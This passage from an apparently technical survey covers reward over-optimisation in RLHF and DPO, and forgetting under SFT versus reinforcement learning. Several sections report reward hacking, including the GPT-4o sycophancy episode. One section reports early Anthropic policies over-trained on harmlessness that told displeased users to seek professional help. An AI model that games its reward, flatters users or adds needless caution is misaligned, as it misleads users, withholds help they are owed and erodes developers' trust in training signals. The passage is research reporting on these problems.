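Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a DPO checkpoint's win rate and either its loss or how often it ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one. Neither of these usual curves showed where the win rate began to decline.

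### Over-optimisation measured with a "gold" reward model

In RLHF, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring it properly would require people to rate answers from many stages of many training runs. Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead of people. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and optimised policies against the proxies alone. They also scored the results with the gold model, so they could plot both the proxy and gold reward curves.

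They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of the final answers, and its KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

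This comes to 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the gold curves in terms of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The square root is convenient because, for small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change. The fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

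where $R$ is the gain in gold score. Here $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses, so this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks, which are at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning, where the gain is $\beta d$. For illustration, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 in the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at a KL of 7.4 with a gain of 1.36. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the peak moves to a KL of 20 and the gain rises to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality declines.

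Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, and it cannot be right near the start of training because its slope there is infinite.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models made over-optimisation milder. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly depended on proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but the formulas did not capture this effect neatly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

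The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so the larger policy did not over-optimise faster. It had less to gain, though, because it started from a higher score.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. The two were more alike when compared by proxy score, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

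Perhaps the most surprising finding is that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL but not the gold score. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting policy, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Noise in the proxy score can exaggerate the gain without making the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold score does not decline in this case. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were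 always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps.

The gold model also makes mistakes. In one example, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far one model drifts from another. A real project also has to deal with the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

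### Separate reward models for training and testing

A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had used a simpler check that works with real human comparisons. It split the comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. It then ran PPO against one, the training model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later the test model's score fell behind. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* puts this divergence at about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust than small ones.

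The test detects errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data, but not errors that both halves share. If raters in both halves favour long answers, both reward models will learn to give long answers higher scores, and those scores will rise together as the policy's answers get longer. The gap between the scores is therefore more like a lower limit on over-optimisation than a measurement of it, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

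An average reward can also hide too much training on one goal and too little on another. Anthropic trained its policy on prompts that tested helpfulness and prompts that tested harmlessness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its helpfulness scores still had room to grow. Earlier policies had gone further, telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. The researchers concluded that those policies had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness.

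How soon the gap between the reward models appears depends on the dataset. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeats the test with best-of-$n$ sampling, where $n$ is the number of answers sampled. The gap appeared only for large $n$ on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, but at around $n = 4$ on SHP, which is based on Reddit users' votes.

### DPO shows the same turn

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this protects it from over-optimisation. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use differently shaped losses. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts at seven strengths of KL constraint, then used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

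With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL constraint weakened. Runs with weak constraints often did best after a quarter of a pass over the data, so the decline began before the model had seen any comparison twice. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fit about equally well, so the formula's fit doesn't show that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason.

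Rafailov and colleagues propose a different cause for the hump in DPO: the gaps in coverage described in "What each method converges to", which let a policy give high probability to answers no one has judged. In a small artificial task with only one comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences absent from the data. Length was also a factor, and it explained more of the change in log-probabilities in smaller models, but correcting for it did not remove the hump.

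### What newer work adds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the link to dataset size that Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly. They model the rewards of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The dataset contains $M$ comparisons, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best achievable gain is then roughly at most

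$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A dataset with $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and has no information about the rest, so it can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those $2M$. A KL budget below $\log(pM)$ leaves some of the information in the data unused, and any movement beyond $\log(pM)$ can only follow the proxy's errors. Because this limit grows with the logarithm of $M$, ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of KL.

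Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score. $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The pattern also held when random choices changed a third of the labels. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only a quarter. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, not policy training. PPO uses much more KL for the same gain, so their KL budget doesn't directly apply to it.

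Fresh labels collected during training should help more than a larger initial dataset, because they cover the answers the policy has started to produce. Under simplified assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each round, adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the gold score. In the illustration with $\beta$ at 0.5, four rounds would more than double the gain at the original peak, which seems unrealistically large. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, but each round brought a smaller improvement than the last.

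Researchers disagree about whether the decline is inevitable. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is never exact. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the proxy overstates every answer's reward by the same amount. The proxy is wrong about every answer but still ranks them perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of inference-time methods such as best-of-$n$, in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Whether an imperfect reward model leads to a decline therefore depends on whether its errors favour the answers that training makes more common.

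Several recent runs with other kinds of proxy reward did decline, sometimes very early:

- In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on rewards from medical marking criteria. Its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. By step 1,000 its reward had climbed to about 0.50, but its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.
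- *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 points, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

The legal model's logged KL was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a small KL does not guarantee safety. The figure may also be larger than it looks, because GRPO software usually reports KL per token, and 0.007 per token adds up to about 3.5 over a 500-token answer.

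None of these rewards came from human preferences, and the rewards in the legal and search examples were easy to satisfy without a correct answer. The examples show that over-optimisation doesn't require a neural reward model, but they provide little evidence about how soon it begins in RLHF. Recent evidence about learned rewards consists mostly of individual cases. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

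### Overfitting, over-optimisation and when to stop

In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation by performance on held-out data. An overfitted model scores worse on its training measure when given new examples, whereas an over-optimised policy scores better on that measure even with new prompts, but the measure itself is wrong.

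| | Overfitting in SFT | Over-optimisation in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the model fits too closely | The exact wording of its demonstrations | The reward model's errors and biases |
| Training curve | Loss keeps falling | Reward keeps rising |
| Same measure on held-out prompts | Gets worse | Keeps improving |
| What reveals the problem | Validation loss, although answers may still be improving | Human ratings or a judge that played no part in training |
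| How developers choose when to stop | Highest reward model score or human rating | KL limit, fixed number of steps, or separate tests |

Overfitting can contribute to over-optimisation in RLHF, because the policy may learn to exploit chance patterns that the reward model has memorised from its comparison data. Anthropic's split test is designed to catch this. DPO is vulnerable to both problems, since it can memorise its preference pairs and also shift probability to answers outside them.

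Reward model scores helped to choose InstructGPT's SFT checkpoint, but they would be a poor way to decide when to stop PPO, because the latest checkpoint would nearly always score highest. A higher score was good evidence of better answers during SFT, when the policy had not trained on the scores. It is much weaker evidence after thousands of PPO updates that train the policy to raise them.

Developers therefore often limit training in advance. InstructGPT's PPO runs stopped after a fixed 256,000 answers and used a KL penalty to discourage over-optimisation. DeepSeek-R1's final reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps but used preference rewards only in the last 400, because its developers found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The earlier steps relied on rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit.

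Separate tests allow a more flexible choice of checkpoint, but they have to measure the right things. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team released a checkpoint with higher scores in maths, coding and reasoning rather than those that did best on chat benchmarks judged by language models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its benchmark results looked good, and users in trials preferred it to the earlier version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model agreed with almost anything, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release.

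## How far the model moves and what it forgets

Training that improves a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. They have tried to predict it from how far training moves the model, which some measure by the change in the probabilities of its answers and others by the change in its weights. Nearly all recent comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning use RLVR, so they don't directly measure forgetting in RLHF.

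### Distance between answers

The most influential of these comparisons, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The paper measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and instruction following.

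They trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the new task with little change in the old scores, whereas SFT lowered the old scores as it raised the new one. The contrast was greatest in maths, where the demonstrations were reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with a distinct style.

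To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that they could run hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognise items of clothing. It then trained further on the digits alone, and the drop in its accuracy on clothing measured how much it forgot. Any even label was correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different policies could score perfectly. SFT used one arbitrary set of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label.

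They then fitted a curve of forgetting against each of several measures of change. $\pi_0$ is the model before finetuning and $\pi$ is the model after. They measured all distances between answers on the new task.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | 0.96 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$ | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between answers | 0.80 |
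| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Models that had moved the same KL distance forgot about the same amount, whether they were trained with SFT or reinforcement learning. In the language models, the first KL measure explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

The link was weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the same KL measure and forgetting, so a straight-line fit would account for 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs, a higher KL did not reliably mean more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on MMLU questions, SFT on its own correct answers lowered performance on other tasks by 34.6 points, with a KL of 39. SFT on a larger model's answers gave a higher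 KL of 48 but a smaller drop of 28.9 points.

A correlation between KL and forgetting could also arise because harsher training increases both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore tested the explanation more directly in the toy task. For each image, they calculated the always-correct label distribution closest to the original network's, then drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these ideal demonstrations forgot less than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that the target distribution matters more than the training method, at least in the toy task. Real language tasks have too many possible answers to calculate the ideal demonstrations.

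Chen and colleagues ran a roughly equivalent experiment on language models. They saved the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run, then trained a fresh copy of the model on them with SFT. The copy learned almost as much as the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Suppose a policy writes many answers and keeps only the correct ones. The result is the closest perfect policy to the original, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, because it removes the wrong answers and leaves the relative odds of the correct ones alone. Shenfeld and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a repetition of this step, in which the policy fits its own correct answers and then samples again. They prove that the process converges to the closest perfect policy the model can represent, under these conditions:

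- There are finitely many possible answers, and the reward is 1 or 0.
- The policies form an exponential family, which roughly means that their log-probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters, apart from a normalising term.
- Some policy in the family earns the full reward.
- Each round fits the correct answers exactly, or with errors small enough to have a finite sum.

Neural networks generally fail the second condition, as the researchers acknowledge. The last condition is also a problem, because an ordinary policy gradient update takes one small step towards the correct answers instead of fitting them fully. The example in "What each method converges to" has two correct answers. The closest perfect policy would keep the odds between them at two to one, but small policy gradient steps raised the odds to about four to one.

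Policy gradient still stays fairly close to the starting policy in this example. At 99 percent success, its divergence from that policy is 0.11, while the smallest possible value is 0.07. SFT on demonstrations that always give the less likely correct answer, which had a starting probability of 0.3, would approach a divergence of 1.20. The theorem therefore explains a tendency better than it describes where a real run ends. It is also about minimising the KL in one direction, while the best predictor of forgetting was the KL in the other.

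Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find out which part of reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point. GRPO and a simpler on-policy method that trains only on correct answers had similar trade-offs. SFT did worse, and so did SimPO, a relative of DPO that trained on correct and incorrect answers from other models. Penalties for wrong answers therefore don't seem to be what prevents forgetting.

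Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their runs. Models trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method without GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot little.

They also varied how fresh the training answers were. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT reached comparable or higher accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Both variants used the SFT loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of fresh answers better than comparing SFT with GRPO.

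### The share of weights that change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same during reinforcement learning, compared with 6 to 15 percent during SFT. The reinforcement learning group included models trained with DPO and KTO, which both learn from fixed preference data. It also included PPO and GRPO models trained on maths and other reasoning tasks.

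Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the changes were not low-rank. When the researchers repeated a DPO run and an on-policy run, training only the weights that had changed the first time, they obtained models nearly identical to the originals.

The source of the data again mattered more than the method. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81 percent unchanged when an earlier SFT stage had trained the model on similar answers, but only about 7 percent when it had not.

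Part of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values is larger for larger weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, the gap is about 0.000008, so their test would miss a weight that moved to the next possible value.

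In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the count with a tolerance that depends on the size of each weight. On a newer set of models, 36 to 92 percent of the weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. The difference between the methods remained large, but some RLVR runs changed most of the weights.

Rounding also hides changes made in training. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured individual GRPO updates with checked answers. About 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99 percent of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value after an update. They explain that Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate (the step size that developers choose) in one update, and the move changes the stored bfloat16 value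 only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a typical update is visible only in weights smaller than about 0.0008. At $5\times10^{-5}$, a rate sometimes used for SFT, the limit is 0.013.

Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues removed the sparsity by storing the weights in a 32-bit format, and the model performed just as well. The share of unchanged weights therefore mainly reflects how small the updates were, which depends partly on the developer's choice of learning rate.

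However, rounding doesn't explain which weights visibly change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a typical weight matrix from one layer, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43 percent expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the structure of the pretrained model.

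### The size and direction of weight changes

The total size of the weight change also differs between methods. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) report its length on a maths task as 6.5 for SFT, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. On a log scale, using the model's own answers thus accounts for roughly half of the eightfold difference.

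Whether a weight change harms a model depends on its direction as well as its size. Ren, Lu and colleagues studied merging two models trained on different tasks by combining their weight changes. They took a model trained on one task with SFT or reinforcement learning and moved its weights the same distance either in a random direction or towards the merged model. Random movement barely affected performance after either method. Movement towards the merged model noticeably hurt the SFT model but not the one trained with reinforcement learning. The effect of direction may be why size predicted forgetting so poorly in the toy task.

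### Training on several tasks

If training on one task damages others, the harm could build up when a model learns several tasks in turn. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with maths, science, logic and coding tasks. The model was trained on all four tasks mixed or one after another, using either SFT or GRPO with checked answers. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

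| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, mixed | +1.5 | +4.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| SFT, one task at a time | −4.9 | −3.8 | −22.0 | −0.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | +2.1 | +8.3 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| GRPO, one task at a time | +3.5 | +14.4 | +12.0 | +2.3 |

The paper reports an average decline of 23.1 percent for the second row. This is the mean of the relative declines, and most of it comes from logic, which fell from 31 to 9 percent. In absolute terms, the average loss is about 8 percentage points. Mixing the tasks avoided the loss altogether, which is encouraging for instruction tuning because its datasets normally mix many tasks.

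Zhu, Jin and colleagues explain the difference by how much the gradients of two tasks interfere. They define interference $I$ as the average inner product of the gradients on tasks $i$ and $j$. A negative value means that a small step that helps one task hurts the other. Their theorem limits its size:

$$|I_{\text{SFT}}| \le M_i M_j, \qquad |I_{\text{GRPO}}| \le V_i V_j$$

Here $M$ limits the typical length of the log-probability gradient on a demonstration, and $V$ limits how much the gradient varies across a group of answers sampled for one prompt. The paper therefore calls interference "norm-limited" in SFT and "variance-limited" in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning bound holds because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so any part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels out. Measured values were about 7 for $M$ and 0.01 for $V$, which would make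 the bounds roughly 50 for SFT and 0.0001 for reinforcement learning.

These bounds are upper limits, so a high limit for SFT does not prove that its tasks interfere. The cancellation should also remove little of the gradient, because log-probability gradients average to zero over the policy's own answers, so what the answers in a group share is mostly sampling noise. With groups of eight, $V$ should be about 94 percent of the typical length of an on-policy gradient, but in the paper's measurements it is about a tenth. If $V$ is small, the main reason is probably that the policy's own answers produce short gradients, not that the advantages sum to zero.

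The weight changes had an average length of about 0.03 under reinforcement learning and 7.4 under SFT. If the optimiser is Adam, small gradients alone cannot explain a gap this large, because Adam rescales them. The gap would have to come from the learning rate, the number of updates, or how consistently successive gradients point the same way. If GRPO used a lower learning rate, its tasks would seem more compatible than they would at equal rates.

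Merging gave the same ranking of methods. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each task and added up the weight changes, the combined model kept about 95 percent of the separate models' performance with GRPO and 66 percent with SFT. In Ren, Lu and colleagues' experiments, the gap between SFT and GRPO depended on the merging method. Simple averaging reduced performance by 22 percent for SFT and 17 percent for GRPO. With a method that removes small and conflicting changes before merging, the losses were 19 percent for SFT and 7 percent for GRPO.

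### Does a lower learning rate stop SFT from forgetting?

Chen and colleagues reported some of the largest differences between SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, on the instruction-following test IFEval, and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. On MMLU, SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered its performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. SFT on MMLU also lowered the model's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark from 41.6 to 11.6 percent, and SFT on Countdown lowered it to zero.

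Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting, but the model did not learn the new task as well, even with ten passes over the data instead of two. This is weak evidence against SFT, since the comparison covered only two rates, ten times apart, and only SFT on the model's own answers.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, searched more widely and also varied the number of examples in each update. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the learning rate from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-5}$ and the number of examples per update from 64 to 16 reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points, which is one question on the 97-question test, but preserved 9.27 more points on older tasks.

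The gentler run took four times as many updates, so its learning rate multiplied by its number of updates was about 80 percent of the other run's. Since Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, the two runs could have moved the weights by similar total amounts. Joshi and colleagues also tracked the size of the weight changes and found no noticeable difference between settings that caused severe forgetting and settings that did not. Smaller steps therefore seem to reduce forgetting for some reason other than a shorter total distance. The study does not explain why.

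For the tool-use task, the on-policy comparison was self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes an answer and a copy that has seen the demonstration provides target probabilities for each token. SDFT is not reinforcement learning, but Joshi and colleagues also repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with GRPO. Each cell below shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks.

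| Model and new task | SFT, original setting | SFT, gentler setting | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in all four experiments and matched GRPO in the first. GRPO learned more on IFEval with the larger model. With the smaller model, GRPO learned more and forgot less on MMLU, and on IFEval it learned less but forgot less.

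Much of the remaining forgetting may be a loss of the ability to write a suitable answer rather than of knowledge. At the highest learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell by 20 to 49 points on free-form tests but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. This could also help explain the zero win rate after training on Countdown, if the model had started answering ordinary requests as if they were arithmetic puzzles.

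### How fair were the comparisons?

Chen and colleagues' original comparison probably made SFT look worse than it needed to. Their paper gives a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the larger models, but Joshi and colleagues found $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT in the released training script and used $5\times10^{-6}$ for GRPO in their reruns. If those were the original settings, SFT had ten times GRPO's learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model. In a simulation Chen and colleagues meant to show why SFT forgets more, the SFT version that forgot had 15 times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning version. At equal rates, SFT failed to learn the new task in the time allowed.

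Joshi and colleagues' comparison with GRPO, by contrast, favors SFT. They chose the gentler SFT settings based on both learning and retention, but reported only one GRPO setting per experiment. A similar search might have improved GRPO. Their comparison with SDFT is fairer, since they searched the settings of both methods and used separate validation data where they had enough. SFT was competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but not on questions from the US bar exam. With losses on older abilities limited to 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3.

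*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss on these grounds because Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for each method, from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for GRPO. They also varied the batch size for SFT and compared the methods at their best trade-offs.

The two studies still disagree about SFT on chemistry. Shenfeld and colleagues report that models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had to lose a good deal of earlier ability to reach high accuracy. Joshi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost only 1.4 on earlier abilities. It was trained with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and 16 examples per update, both of which the *RL's Razor* search also covered, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting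 reported in Shenfeld's later paper on SDFT, and they don't know why.

A third study gives reason to doubt that KL is the right measure. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL from the original was larger. This does not directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because the researchers measured KL on the older tasks rather than the new one. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so it may have repaired earlier damage rather than avoided it. The paper gives neither the KL values nor the learning rates, so readers cannot tell how large the difference in KL was or whether the training settings were fair to both methods.

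Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's circuits than SFT does. A circuit is the group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the model uses for a task. The circuit they found after reinforcement learning contained 68 percent of the original circuit's heads, compared with 52 percent after SFT. But the circuits were so large that the same number of heads chosen at random would have included about 51 percent of the original heads for reinforcement learning and 46 percent for SFT. The advantage for reinforcement learning looks real in this one model, but the overlap after SFT is barely above chance. It would help to know how much the circuits found by two searches of the same model overlap.

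SFT does not always cause severe forgetting, and comparisons at a single default learning rate exaggerate reinforcement learning's advantage. On-policy training still seems to retain more when the model is small or the new task is hard for the model, and it tolerates a wider range of settings. The evidence that fresh answers reduce forgetting also still holds, because some of it comes from comparisons that kept the SFT loss and changed only the answers.

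### Forgetting under RLHF

RLHF caused forgetting in InstructGPT. After PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the everyday reasoning test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" because it came from training the model to follow people's wishes.

Their remedy was to keep training on some of the original pretraining text during PPO. They added a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for predicting this text:

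$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining data and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, is the weight of the new term. Mixing in pretraining data reduced the drops in performance on all of these benchmarks, and labellers liked the answers no less. The model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

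A stronger KL penalty worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues raised it to 100 times its usual strength, which sharply reduced the reward but did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Measuring the KL from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. The penalty probably fell short because it only covers answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while pretraining text covers a much wider range. *RL's Razor* also measures KL only on the new task, so its measure may predict forgetting less well after RLHF on a broad mixture of requests than after training on one narrow task.

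How much ability a model loses also depends on its size. In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, RLHF made small models considerably worse on standard benchmarks. After RLHF, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it did.

The recent RLVR experiments on instruction following are probably the closest to RLHF, because they change how the model responds to ordinary requests. They also caused the most forgetting under reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval, it lost 3.4 points on other tasks with GRPO and 7.7 with REINFORCE, but it lost nothing on average when trained on MMLU or Countdown. IFEval was also the only task on which removing the KL penalty clearly worsened the Llama models' trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting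 others. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did. RLHF may therefore cause more forgetting than the maths and science results suggest, especially if the reward model gives high scores to answers very different from the starting model's.

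## Performance on problems unlike the training data

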